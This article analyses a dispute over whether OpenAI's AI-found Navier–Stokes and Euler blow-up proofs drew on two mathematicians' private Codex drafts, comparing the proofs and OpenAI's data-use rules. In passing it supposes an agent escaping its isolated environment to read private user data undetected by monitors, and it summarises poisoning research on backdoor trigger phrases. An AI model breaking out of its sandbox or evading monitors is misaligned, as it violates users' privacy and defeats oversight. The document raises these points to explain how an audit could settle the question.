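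TNW listed the agents' logs among the facts that would settle the matter. An outside mathematician could search the 2.7 million messages for when a group first tried a smooth force, and see whether the idea came from another agent, a member of staff or a published paper. The logs would be less useful for judging whether it came from training, because a model can use something it has learned without the source appearing in the logs.

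## Could the Codex drafts have influenced OpenAI's model?

Whatever the pair typed into Codex went to OpenAI's servers. To influence the proof, it then had to reach the internal model or the people directing it, which could have happened in five ways. An employee could have read the pair's sessions. An agent could have retrieved them. Someone who knew their contents could have put the idea into a prompt. OpenAI could have trained the model on the text of the sessions. Finally, data about how the pair used Codex could have made the model slightly better in general, without teaching it anything about fluids.

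### Reading, retrieval and prompts

OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work. Read literally, the denial doesn't cover employees outside the project, such as anyone who reviews conversations for abuse. TNW reported a statement by Noam Brown that nobody looked at the pair's prompts, which would cover those employees too.

OpenAI's behaviour on 6 September is some evidence that the denial is true. When the company contacted the pair that day, it had concluded from the rumour that they had solved Navier–Stokes, and Bubeck offered them the academic credit in writing. He says he was surprised to learn on the call that they had solved Euler instead. Anyone who had read the drafts would have known this, and would have had little reason to offer the pair priority for a theorem they had not proved. Bubeck could have feigned his surprise, but he sent the offer before the call.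 It is weaker evidence about colleagues who might have read something and not told him.

The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, which should not have contained private Codex sessions. An agent could have reached those only by leaving its isolated environment and getting into the systems where OpenAI keeps user data. There is no public evidence that any agent did. OpenAI's monitors had missed misbehaviour before, so a lack of alarms does not rule it out, but a full record of the commands the agents ran would show whether any agent did this.

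A prompt could have carried the pair's idea only if someone had read the sessions or heard about them from a reader, so OpenAI's denial that it read them covers this route too. It doesn't cover a tip about the method from outside the company, but in that case Codex would not be the source. OpenAI's staff also used Codex to condense the agents' ideas into new prompts, and the models behind Codex may have learned from users. If so, Codex could have added something from the drafts without the staff recognising it. This seems remote, since Codex was working from the agents' own results, and examining the prompts would help settle the question.

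### Training and general improvement

OpenAI has been less definite about training. Its announcement left open the possibility that de-identified data had contributed, and the assurance it gave a day later covered only Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months.

OpenAI trains on what users write. Its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists information that users "provide or generate" among its sources. The pair's drafts could therefore have entered the training data, but Popular AI is right that there is no evidence proving that their private work trained the model behind the proof.

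Usage data can also improve a model without passing on anybody's ideas. Suppose a mathematician asks Codex to check an argument and gives the answer a thumbs up because it found a real gap. OpenAI could use that rating to reward careful checking, which would make its next model slightly better at checking any proof. The pair used GPT-6 Astra to audit their arguments, so any ratings they gave it would have been of this kind. The caveat in the announcement may refer only to this kind of general improvement, which Mark Chen acknowledged. One mathematician's contribution to it would be tiny and practically impossible to measure, and using that contribution would be hard to describe as taking a proof.

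Training on de-identified drafts could still teach a model the pair's method, as well as improving it generally. OpenAI says only that it takes steps to "reduce" the personal information in its training data, and a mathematical idea is not personal information. A draft that explains how to choose each layer of a flow so that the leftover force stays smooth is just as clear with the names deleted. Removing them mostly makes the draft harder to trace. Once OpenAI has cut the link between a text and an account, it can no longer look up what came from Buckmaster and has to search by content. This may be why, on 8 September, it could not rule out a contribution.

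### OpenAI's rules for Codex

The rules are on a help page, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, in wording that dates from about the beginning of June 2026. On 13 September Popular AI described the same defaults for individual, business and API customers as current, so they very probably applied in August too. (The API is the service through which developers connect their own software to OpenAI's models and pay by use.)

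| Account or content | May OpenAI train on it? | What changes this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual plan, including Codex | Yes, by default | The user can opt out, but only for new conversations |
| Conversation in which the user rated an answer | Yes, possibly the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | Not giving a rating |
| Full Codex environment | Depends on a separate Codex setting | Only that setting; the general opt-out has no effect on it |
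| ChatGPT Business or Enterprise | No, by default | An explicit opt-in, where OpenAI offers one |
| API | No, by default | The account owner can opt in, for all projects or some |

For mathematicians, the setting for full environments may matter more than the other settings. An environment is the workspace in which Codex operates, including the files it can open and edit. In a project like the pair's, those files could include the drafts and the Lean code. Because this setting is separate, a user could switch off training in ChatGPT, believe that everything was covered, and still have the environment setting on. The help page does not give the default for this setting.

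The opt-out also applies only to new conversations. A user who opted out on 20 August would have protected a session begun on 21 August but not one from 15 August. It is unclear how the opt-out applies to a session that began before it and continued afterward, and people commonly use coding tools this way.

The rules for the earlier part of the project are less clear. In the version of 13 March 2026, OpenAI listed ChatGPT, Sora and Operator as examples of services for individuals and did not mention Codex or ratings. The list began with "such as", so the rules may have covered Codex anyway.

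OpenAI also offers some organisations that use its API free daily tokens on traffic they agree to share. This could appeal to a research group with a large bill, though nothing suggests that Buckmaster's group accepted such an offer. This data sharing is not available to Enterprise customers or to those with zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store inputs and outputs after answering.

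### Were the drafts eligible?

Whether OpenAI was allowed to train on the drafts depends on which plan the pair used and whether they had opted out. Neither fact appears to be public. TNW listed the plan and the data's eligibility for training among the facts that would help settle the dispute.

If the pair had individual plans and never changed the settings, everything they typed was eligible for training. If they had opted out before the project began, the only eligible material was conversations they rated and any environments they shared. If they used a business plan or the API, nothing was eligible unless somebody had opted in. Buckmaster's "large bill" would fit API use, but it would also fit several expensive individual subscriptions.

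Buckmaster and Alpöge may have had separate accounts. If they kept the same draft in both, it was only as well protected as it was in the weaker account. For example, Buckmaster could have had a business plan with every data-sharing setting off while Alpöge worked on the same file from a personal subscription. But if all the Codex work went through Buckmaster's account, OpenAI's assurance about his prompts covers all of that work, which is much more than its wording suggests.

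OpenAI's assurance covered only Buckmaster and only two months, which may hint at what it was based on. If OpenAI had found that Buckmaster's account was exempt from training, that would explain why the statement concerned only him, but not why it covered only two months, unless he had opted out or changed plans in early July. If OpenAI had instead found that it last added user data to the model's training set before early July, that would explain the two months, but the assurance would then have applied equally to Alpöge, and OpenAI could have said so. The limits may also simply reflect that reporters had asked about Buckmaster and that the breakthrough fell within those two months. The word "prompts" is also ambiguous, because a draft in a file that Codex opens is not strictly a prompt, although "in any way" suggests that OpenAI meant everything.

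Eligible drafts might not have ended up in the training data. OpenAI says it "may" use such content, and developers discard much of the text they collect.

### Could the August drafts have arrived in time?

According to Buckmaster, he and Alpöge obtained their decisive results on 15 August. OpenAI had been training the internal model since 28 August. Whether thirteen days was enough for the Codex drafts to influence the model depends on what kind of training began on 28 August.

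Developers train a large model in stages. In pretraining, they train it to predict each next token in trillions of tokens of text. They assemble most of this text beforehand, and a large run usually takes weeks or months. In later stages, they train the model on smaller, more selective material, such as examples of good answers. These stages also include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

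OpenAI has not said which stage of training began on 28 August, but the dates suggest a stage after pretraining. It says that a "step change" in the model's performance helped to prompt the effort it launched on 1 September, four days after training began. A model is very unlikely to have gone from nothing to well beyond GPT-6 Astra in four days of pretraining, so OpenAI probably started from a model it had already pretrained. The further trained version that it gave the agents partway through the effort would also fit this, because reinforcement learning produces usable versions as it goes along.

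If this is right, the pair's August drafts were probably too late for pretraining. They could still have entered at a later stage of training, because a developer can add material between rounds. OpenAI would have had to collect the sessions, remove personal details, filter the text and turn it into training material within about three weeks of the breakthrough. An automated system could do that, but it is not publicly known whether OpenAI's works that fast.

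| When the pair wrote the drafts | What they probably contained | How they could have reached the internal model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 15 August | Work on the literature, preliminary results and the porous-medium blow-up | Any stage, depending on their age |
| 15 to 27 August | The forced Boussinesq and Euler proofs and their Lean verification | A later stage, if OpenAI processed them within days or weeks |
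| 28 to 31 August | Attempts to understand the proofs and make them readable | Only as material added during training, most likely for the version introduced partway through the effort |

A draft could affect the model more in a later stage of training than in pretraining. A Codex session could become a practice task, such as finding the gap in an unfinished proof, and the model might attempt that task many times instead of reading the text once. The August drafts also had a better chance of reaching this later stage than pretraining, and a few texts can have a large effect there.

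OpenAI's two-month assurance does not cover the older drafts, which had more time to enter the training data but did not contain the Euler proof. They could still have shown that two serious mathematicians were trying to make Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's forces smooth, and that this had worked for the porous medium equation. Buckmaster first became suspicious because of the approach OpenAI chose, and drafts from the spring might have been enough to suggest it.

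### What a model keeps from a text

Each training text slightly changes a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, rather than being stored as a file. Later texts change the parameters again. Researchers have measured how much of a text a model retains by planting texts in the training data and testing the model for them after training.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained matching versions of models with and without planted material such as book passages, biographies and test questions. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Models remembered a planted text better when it appeared more often relative to the rest of the training data. For example, a password that appeared once was easier to recover after training on the smaller collection. The researchers also planted texts at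 different points in training, and found that models could forget a text that did not appear again.

Suppose the Codex drafts came to 5 million tokens, a generous estimate, in a training set of 20 trillion. They would then make up one token in 4 million. A model would be unlikely to reproduce a passage that appeared only once in a training set of that size.

But the pair revised the same arguments for months, so the training data could have contained dozens of nearly identical drafts, unless OpenAI removed duplicates, as developers usually do. Any August drafts would also have come late in training, so less training would have followed to weaken their effect on the model.

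A small number of documents can also have an effect out of proportion to their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents that taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough for every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the largest model, the planted documents made up about one in every 600,000 training tokens. But producing gibberish after a trigger phrase is much easier to learn than a proof, and all 250 documents taught the same behavior.

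The Navier–Stokes question depends on whether a model can absorb what a text says, which is different from reciting it. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tested both in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They inserted passages about invented subjects into the training of partly trained models. They checked whether a model could complete sentences from a passage, complete the same facts in different words, and combine facts from several sentences. Reading a passage improved all three, especially recall of the exact wording, but the gains faded as training went on. So a model can pick up some of a text's meaning from a single reading and later lose it.

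The evidence suggests that individual examples can matter more in later stages of training. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematical model repeatedly on a single problem, and its score on a standard set of 500 other problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Much of this gain came from learning to present answers in the right format, but 8.6 percentage points did not. Because the test problems were different, this is closer to general improvement than to copying a solution or learning a method. In *Extracting Alignment Data in Open Models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found more direct traces by getting models to reproduce material from later stages, including reinforcement learning. They detected at least ten times as much of it when they compared meaning rather than wording.

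None of these experiments tested whether training on a proof helps a model later find a harder proof of a related theorem. The models were also far smaller than OpenAI's, and larger models generally memorize more of their training data.

Training on the drafts could have made the model slightly more inclined to try a smooth force built up in layers, since this would require it to retain very little. But that would have helped little, because OpenAI says it had already assigned groups of agents to the versions of the problem with a smooth force. The agents would have gained much more from the technique for keeping the force smooth, but it takes many pages of estimates, the kind of detail a model is least likely to retain from a few readings. Training on the drafts could therefore have happened without making much difference, though it is a more serious possibility that the model retained a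 few sentences stating the key trick than that it retained only a vague hint or the whole proof.

### What would settle it

The easiest thing to check is the accounts. Buckmaster and Alpöge could say which plans they used and what their settings are now, and OpenAI presumably has a record of earlier changes. If both accounts were exempt from training for the whole project, with no rated conversations and no shared environments, OpenAI could have trained on the drafts only by mistake or by breaking its own rules. If either account was eligible for training, someone would have to look at the training data.

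A search of that data is feasible. Liu and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, which takes the output of an open model and finds matching passages among trillions of tokens of its training text within seconds. OpenAI would need a similar index of its own data, which it might have to build. The pair could give their drafts to an outside auditor, who could run the search without publishing them or seeing the rest of the data. The auditor would have to look for similar content as well as identical wording, since Barbero and colleagues' result shows how much a search for wording can miss. The search would also have to cover the training data of earlier models whose output OpenAI used as synthetic data, because an idea could have passed from a draft through one of those models into the next.

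A thorough search that found nothing would nearly rule out training on the drafts. Finding the drafts would show that they had reached the model, but not that they had helped.

An auditor could check the agents' logs for whether an agent had opened user data and where the idea of a smooth force first came up. OpenAI would probably want to remove details of its internal systems before releasing the logs, so the auditor would need to see the originals. But the logs could not show whether an idea came from training.

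Researchers can also test a model directly, by measuring whether it assigns a text a higher probability than it would if the text had not been in its training data. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) reports strong versions of this test on models of up to 1 billion parameters. Under realistic conditions, given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the test would pick the right one less than 70% of the time. Testing many drafts together would give clearer evidence than testing one, but probably not enough to decide a dispute like this.

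Only an experiment could show whether the drafts influenced the model. OpenAI would take the model as it was before any training on the drafts, repeat the later training without them, and test both versions on Navier–Stokes under the same conditions. If the drafts were in the pretraining data, OpenAI would also have to repeat pretraining, which would cost far more.

The attempts on the problem would be expensive too. At GPT-6 Astra's public price, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million, so five attempts with each version would cost around $65 million before any retraining. Even then the result might be unclear, because agents can succeed or fail by luck. If the version with the drafts succeeded all five times and the version without them never did, that would be strong evidence that the drafts mattered. But if the version without them succeeded three times,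 a gap at least that large in the drafts' favour would occur by chance more than one time in five.

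## Do the proofs themselves suggest borrowing?

When OpenAI conceded that it could not rule out de-identified data, it added that the two sides' proofs "differ significantly". Outsiders can check this claim, unlike most of OpenAI's account, because both sides have published proofs. It holds up well for Navier–Stokes but less well for Euler, because the pair reported in November that they had also had a second, unreleased proof, which by their description works much like OpenAI's.

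### Building a blow-up in layers

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa build a blow-up out of waves. They start with a smooth flow that contains shear, meaning that neighbouring parts of the fluid slide past each other. Then they add a tiny wave, confined to a small region and much finer than the flow around it. The shear makes the wave grow exponentially. Because the wave is fine, its velocity changes steeply over a short distance, so its shear can exceed that of the original flow even while its speed stays modest. It can then amplify a still finer wave more quickly. If each round takes half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, by the end of which the shear becomes infinite. *Finite time blow-up for the hypodissipative Navier Stokes equations with a force* (2024), which they wrote with Fan Zheng, states that the solution in their forced Euler work stays smooth everywhere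 except at a single point.

Tao likens Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method to convex integration, an older technique that also adds ever finer waves to a flow. The difference, he writes, is that in their method the coarse flow affects the fine waves but they barely affect it.

The waves together do not quite solve the equations, because each leaves an error that the outside force has to make up for. The force needed for any one wave is smooth, but the total may not be, because differentiating a wave multiplies it by its frequency. Suppose a wave has a frequency of one million and leaves an error of one trillionth. The error's first derivative is then about one millionth, its second about one, and its third about one million. If the errors keep shrinking at this rate as the frequency rises, the second derivatives do not shrink and the third derivatives grow without limit. For the total force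 to be smooth, the errors must shrink faster than one over any power of the frequency.

The rough force in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's Euler result, *Blow-up for the incompressible 3D-Euler equations with uniform C^{1,1/2−ε} ∩ L² force* (2023), fell well short of this. With weakened viscosity, they and Zheng obtained a force with little more than one derivative. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa did better for the porous medium equation, where their force was smooth in space. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* explains that they achieved this by using approximations of increasing order, with more correction terms for finer layers.

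### What the pair added

For the porous medium, Alpöge and colleagues made the force smooth in time as well. Computing a correction normally involves differentiating the previous one, which loses some smoothness, so they cut off the highest frequencies to keep this loss from building up. They then controlled the derivatives in space and time together, layer by layer.

The Boussinesq and Euler proofs needed a new idea because a wave that has finished growing can obstruct the next one. In the Boussinesq case, the temperature steepens as the fluid's spin grows. The steep temperature drives the next wave, but the shear that comes with the spin would obstruct it. Alpöge and colleagues explain how the earlier proof handles this in their November paper on the unforced Euler equations. The force rotates the wave, which reverses the production of spin. The pair tune a single number so that the spin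 and the wave's sideways tilt return to zero at the same moment while the temperature stays steep, and the wave then stays still as the next one grows.

Their published Euler proof uses the same trick for a flow that swirls around an axis, with circulation (a measure of the swirl) replacing temperature. So in these proofs the force both steers the waves and absorbs the remaining errors. Alpöge and Buckmaster say in the first line of the Boussinesq proof that it follows Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme.

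### OpenAI's vortex

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution is a single vortex. Fluid spirals in towards a vertical axis, spins faster as it approaches, and flows out upwards and downwards. The vortex shrinks as it speeds up. Its radius shrinks slightly faster than its height, so it becomes an ever thinner column. If τ is the time left before the blow-up, the core of the vortex follows these rules, up to constant factors:

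radius ≈ τ^(1/2), height ≈ τ^(1/2−h), speed ≈ τ^(−1/2−h)

Here h is a fixed positive number below 1/100. The energy of the core is roughly its volume times the square of the speed, or τ^(1/2−3h), so the energy falls to zero even as the speed becomes infinite. If h is 0.005, a millionfold decrease in τ shrinks the radius 1,000-fold, raises the speed about 1,070-fold and reduces the core's energy about 800-fold. Viscosity never becomes negligible, because it carries rotation outwards at a rate comparable to that at which the inflow carries it inwards.

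To a first approximation, the core needs no force. Neither does the fluid far from the axis, which only circles. The difficulty is in the ring-shaped region between them, where joining the two flows leaves a momentum imbalance that grows without bound. A force that corrected this imbalance directly would also become infinite.

OpenAI instead fills this region with small waves, which it calls pulses, that carry momentum to where it is missing. A pulse can do this even though its velocity averages to zero around the ring, because the fluid moving outwards carries more rotation than the fluid moving inwards. The net effect is to shift rotation outwards. The construction uses two families of pulses because momentum has to balance both around the axis and along it.

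The outside force starts each pulse with an exponentially small push. The pulse then grows by drawing energy from the vortex's shear, until the shear has made it so fine that viscosity damps it out. The pulses cancel the worst of the imbalance. OpenAI removes what is left in repeated rounds of correction, each making the remaining error vanish faster near the singularity. Adding up infinitely many corrections leaves an error that is smooth through the moment of blow-up, and this error is the outside force.

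Lei and Ren give the same description in two papers that claim no original mathematics. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) covers the vortex, and *Part II: Residual Correction via Oscillatory Pulses* (2026) covers the pulses. Their later simplified proof names two ideas they took from OpenAI. One is a way to alter the vortex in one region without disturbing the rest, by keeping five running totals fixed. The other is a set of conditions under which two families of pulses can supply exactly the momentum required. Neither idea appears in Buckmaster and Alpöge's account of how their forced proofs work.

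### The Navier–Stokes comparison

The pair's closest work from before the September announcements was on the hypo-dissipative version. It was still unpublished in November, so the nearest published comparison is with their Euler proof.

| | The pair's published Euler proof | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statement | Blow-up with a smooth force and no viscosity | Blow-up with a smooth force for every positive viscosity |
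| Solution | A swirling flow built up from ever finer waves | One shrinking vortex surrounded by short-lived pulses |
| What must become infinite | Vorticity | Speed |
| Job of the small waves | Each amplifies the next until the flow blows up | They cancel the imbalance around the vortex |
| Job of the force | Steers the waves and absorbs errors | Starts the pulses and absorbs errors |
| Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | The acknowledged starting point | Not among the 16 references |

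The main difference is that the small waves produce the blow-up in the layered method, while in OpenAI's proof the vortex blows up and the waves make the equations hold around it. OpenAI's proof depends on the action of fine waves on a coarse flow, which Tao found almost absent from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method. In that respect it is closer to convex integration, and OpenAI cites earlier work of that kind on the Euler equations as a precedent.

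The two proofs still share some broad features. In both, small waves draw energy from the shear of a larger flow, the scales get finer towards the singularity, and a smooth force absorbs the remaining terms. A mathematician could get all three features from published work.

It is puzzling, then, that Bubeck conceded to reporters that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method, especially since, according to Scientific American, he also said that OpenAI's Euler solution used totally different means. Judging by the mechanisms, the Navier–Stokes proof is the less similar of the two. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method "forcing", so Bubeck may have conceded only that both sides used a smooth force. It is hard to read more into the remark because the magazine paraphrased him.

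Quanta Magazine went further and wrote that both teams appeared to have found a smooth version of the "infinite cascade" of layers. That is a fair description of the pair's work, but not of OpenAI's vortex. Quanta was writing within hours of the release of a very long proof.

The best-known mathematicians quoted that week did not compare the proofs either. Tao explained the pair's method before OpenAI released anything. Córdoba told Scientific American that he and Martínez-Zoroa were "a little bit in shock", and that it would be a big surprise if the problem was solved. Fefferman praised the two men for their contribution to the field. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay on the affair, lists as disputed whether OpenAI's agents followed their programme. Judging by the published mathematics, the Navier–Stokes proof does not follow that programme closely, though the agents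 may well have learned from it.

### The two Euler proofs

OpenAI's Euler proof is much closer to the layered method. A flow amplifies a packet of waves, the packet's shear amplifies the next packet, and so on indefinitely. OpenAI cites five papers that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa wrote together or with others, and points out that the pair's forced Euler proof also uses one layer to amplify a smaller one. In *Finite-time blowup of the Euler equation without forcing*, his exposition of OpenAI's proof, Zheng, who co-wrote the weakened-viscosity paper with them, noted that the proof is also related to the increasingly accurate approximations in the pair's porous-medium paper.

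OpenAI builds its waves from a family of exact solutions that Craik and Criminale published in 1986. Take a flow whose velocity is a linear function of position, u = Dx, where D is a matrix, and add a wave of the form aF(k·x). The vector k gives the direction in which the wave varies and how fine it is, a gives the direction and size of its velocity, and F is a repeating shape such as a sine curve. If a is perpendicular to k, the wave moves fluid only along its own crests. The troublesome nonlinear term then vanishes for the wave acting on itself, and the combined flow solves the Euler equations exactly, provided that D itself describes a possible flow and that

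k′ = −Dᵀk

a′ = −Da + 2k(k·Da)/|k|²

where the prime means the rate of change in time. The first equation describes how the background flow turns and stretches the wave, and the second how the wave's strength changes. Each new wave starts in a direction in which the previous wave's shear makes it grow. As it grows it also turns, and this puts it in position to amplify the next one. The pair's published Euler proof uses the outside force to do the turning.

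OpenAI's proof has no external force to absorb the error terms, so OpenAI removes them by choosing the starting flow. For each new wave, it fixes how far particles must have moved by a later time, then works out the initial velocity that would take them there.

All this is fairly different from what the pair published in September. But in November, Alpöge and colleagues wrote that Alpöge and Buckmaster had completed a second proof of blow-up for the forced Euler equations before OpenAI released its Euler paper. They say this proof used the same Craik–Criminale mechanism as OpenAI's, including the same simplified equations for the strength of a wave. They also say they had developed much of the argument for removing the force in their unpublished hypo-dissipative work.

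Alpöge had hinted at this on 8 September. In the post collected by eChai, he said that OpenAI's proof resembled another of the pair's Euler proofs, and recalled that they used to make puns about its ansatz (the assumed form of the solution), such as "smooth criminale". He did not say which of OpenAI's proofs he was reading, but it was probably the Euler one, since OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper does not cite Craik and Criminale. The pun modestly supports the pair's later account but is not independent proof, because Alpöge could have seen the name in OpenAI's paper that day.

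OpenAI also points out that its Euler result is unforced and the pair's is forced, but this difference is weak evidence about where the ideas came from. The pair's unforced proof began as a text that Anthropic's models wrote from the pair's drafts on forced Euler and the hypo-dissipative equations. If Anthropic's models could get from those drafts to an unforced proof, OpenAI's might have too.

The resemblance could still have an innocent explanation. The waves had been in the literature for forty years, and OpenAI's paper cites a proposal by Fabijonas and Holm to stack them. Anyone looking for a wave that a larger flow can amplify, and that produces no error by acting on itself, has a good reason to choose them. The simplified equations then follow largely by calculation, so their appearance in both proofs is probably not a second coincidence. The pair also relied heavily on language models,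 including OpenAI's, and related models may suggest the same tool to different users without having seen anyone's drafts.

On the other hand, Le Dizès and Leblanc had shown that Fabijonas and Holm's stacked waves generally satisfy the equations only along the path of a single particle. That could have put people off the idea, so it would be a notable coincidence if two teams independently revived it within weeks of each other.

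Whether the pair's unreleased proof could have influenced OpenAI's work depends partly on when they finished it. "Before OpenAI released its paper" could mean mid-August or 7 September. OpenAI's agents finished their Euler proof before the final Navier–Stokes effort, which ended on 5 September, so a draft from 6 September could not have influenced them. An August draft could have, if the model had been trained on it. Any influence could then have passed into the Navier–Stokes work, because OpenAI gave the Navier–Stokes agents the Euler proof to start from.

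Bubeck's claim of "totally different means" is weak evidence that nobody at OpenAI read the drafts. Someone who knew about the unreleased proof would have had reason not to make that claim, because the pair could embarrass OpenAI by publishing the proof. But the claim isn't evidence about whether a model was trained on the drafts, since that could have happened without Bubeck's knowledge.

### How much a similarity proves

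A similarity between the proofs is evidence of borrowing only to the extent that it is more likely with borrowing than without it. Buckmaster's original red flag, the use of a smooth force, is weak evidence by this standard because statements C and D call for a force and the layered programme was public. Tao also wrote that experts already widely expected a blow-up with a smooth force to be possible.

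Suppose someone starts by thinking there is a 10% chance that the drafts influenced OpenAI's model. Each row of the table starts from that 10% and shows how it should change if they learn one further fact. All the numbers are made up to illustrate the reasoning.

| Fact about the proofs | Chance of this if the drafts had an influence | Chance of this if they had none | New probability of influence |
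| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both use a smooth force | 95% | 80% | 12% |
| Their main mechanisms differ | 50% | 90% | 6% |
| Both use the same unusual ansatz | 60% | 15% | 31% |
| Both contain the same odd mistake | 20% | 0.1% | 96% |

In the first row, a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying these by 95/80 gives odds of about 1.2 to 9, or 12%. The smooth force hardly changes the estimate because it was likely with or without borrowing. A shared mistake raises it greatly because, although borrowing would usually not produce one, independent work almost never would.

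The Navier–Stokes proofs fit the first two rows, which together would lower the 10% to about 7%. The Craik–Criminale waves belong in the third row if the unreleased proof is as the pair describe it and is old enough. Their weight as evidence depends on how unusual it was to choose them, which specialists could judge better after seeing the draft.

Coincidences of timing are even weaker evidence. On the night the pair published, three other researchers, Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar, released a candidate for an unforced Euler blow-up found with a neural network. Tao called their work completely independent and the timing sheer coincidence. But their method was quite different and they did not yet have a rigorous proof, so the episode does not show that two teams would independently pick the same mechanism.

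A shared mistake would be hard to find in the finished theorems because both sides checked their proofs in Lean. The written explanations or the agents' messages could still contain one, such as a wrong citation, an assumption the proof never uses, or a failed approach that both sides tried in the same unusual way.

Matching arbitrary choices would also suggest borrowing. In OpenAI's Euler proof, the number of correction terms grows as the wave's frequency to the power of one millionth, but any sufficiently small exponent would have worked. If an August draft used one millionth in the same place, that would be suggestive, though people and models both tend to choose round numbers. A dozen such matches would be very hard to explain as chance, as would shared private nicknames or unusual notation.

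The comparison has to use drafts from before OpenAI's release. The pair's November paper and OpenAI's Euler paper both use Craik–Criminale waves, choose the starting flow by fixing where particles end up, and use a wave profile with a narrow, steep rise and a long, shallow fall. But OpenAI's paper had been public for about ten weeks by then, so these similarities can't establish who had the ideas first. The unreleased forced proof could establish this if the pair published it and OpenAI's records of their Codex sessions confirmed its date.

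## What was said in the calls of 6 September

The only public record of the two calls is what people wrote about them afterwards. Buckmaster posted his statement at 11:58 p.m. New York time on Monday 7 September, according to Scientific American, a little over a day after the calls. Bubeck replied with a short post that referred to "false and inflammatory allegations" without addressing any individually, and promised to say more the next day. He posted his full account on X on 8 September, TNW reported. The two accounts agree on a good deal, although Buckmaster wrote from a slightly fresher memory and Bubeck knew which claims he had to answer.

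### The messages to Alpöge

Bubeck says he contacted Alpöge first, to coordinate the two sides' releases. In his text, which later circulated as a screenshot, he announced a proof of Navier–Stokes found "with very little human input" and said OpenAI's main concern was to credit the pair with being first. He promised them "all the academic accolades for this historic result".

Alpöge replied by asking which theorem OpenAI was claiming. "Navier–Stokes" could have meant any of Fefferman's four statements, and proving A would have been a very different result from proving C. Bubeck answered that it was forced blow-up in R³ (infinite space) and T³ (a periodic box). Buckmaster quotes another line from the reply, in which Bubeck described the force as smooth and referred to "option c and d in Fefferman".

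OpenAI made the offer in the mistaken belief that the pair had proved Navier–Stokes. The offer is still useful evidence because it included Alpöge, even though OpenAI, by Bubeck's account, thought the project was at least partly Anthropic's. Alpöge's job was apparently no obstacle while OpenAI thought he had already solved the problem, but it became one when the conversation turned to who could sign OpenAI's proof.

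### What OpenAI proposed

Buckmaster spoke to Bubeck and the other OpenAI mathematician twice that afternoon. Neither he nor Bubeck says which remarks were made in which call. Once OpenAI knew that Buckmaster and Alpöge had a result for the Euler equations and not for Navier–Stokes, its plan for a joint announcement no longer applied, and they discussed other arrangements. Buckmaster lists two, and the accounts from Bubeck, Altman and OpenAI add a third, along with the original plan.

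| Proposal | Who reports it | Alpöge's place in it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both sides announce together, and OpenAI recognises the pair's priority | OpenAI and Bubeck | Shares the credit |
| The pair post their Euler result, and OpenAI posts Navier–Stokes the next day | Buckmaster; Altman says only that the pair could go first | Stays on the Euler paper |
| Buckmaster writes up OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | Buckmaster, Bubeck and Altman | Left out |
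| The pair use OpenAI's internal model to get from Euler to Navier–Stokes themselves | Bubeck | Unresolved, because he works at Anthropic |

Buckmaster writes that if OpenAI posted after him and Alpöge, it would say that the two deserved the Clay prize and were the "closest humans to the problem". The Clay Mathematics Institute decides who receives the prize, so OpenAI could only recommend them, but a recommendation from the company whose model had found the proof would have had some influence. Buckmaster does not describe this plan as excluding Alpöge, but Live Science reported that both offers required cutting him from authorship. Simon Willison wrote, more accurately, that OpenAI would either wait for Buckmaster to publish or have him write a paper, without Alpöge as a co-author, about its result.

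Buckmaster does not say when the pair would have had to post, so it is unclear how long OpenAI would have waited. He turned the plan down, but events followed almost the same order, with the pair publishing just before midnight on Monday and OpenAI announcing its result on Tuesday. The main difference was that Buckmaster published his own account of the weekend alongside the papers, so he probably objected more to the story that would have accompanied the plan than to the order.

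The accounts differ slightly on who would write the paper. Buckmaster says that he "alone" was to write it and acknowledge that an internal OpenAI model had resolved the problem. He had not yet seen the proof, which OpenAI had told him was about 100 pages long. Bubeck and Altman describe a rewrite of OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster as lead author, which implies co-authors, presumably from OpenAI.

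Bubeck says the two sides were brainstorming, but Buckmaster says he declined proposals. Altman wrote that "we offered" them, which is closer to Buckmaster's version and suggests that Bubeck was speaking for the company.

### Which paper?

Bubeck and Buckmaster agree that Bubeck raised Alpöge's employer as a difficulty. Bubeck recalls saying that "it would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee". Buckmaster remembers nearly the same remark, and adds that Bubeck found it "so annoying" that Alpöge worked at Anthropic. But Buckmaster also writes that Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship". Bubeck insists that he "never ever" wanted Alpöge's name taken off work that Alpöge had done himself, and says he was talking about the rewrite.

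These statements seem contradictory, but Buckmaster does not say which paper he means. His complaint directly follows the proposal that he write up Navier–Stokes alone, which suggests he means that paper, and both offers he lists leave the Euler paper with him and Alpöge. But "removed" is an odd word for an unwritten paper that had no authors yet. Live Science took the reading less favorable to OpenAI, reporting that Bubeck had pushed to cut Alpöge from the paper the two mathematicians were preparing.

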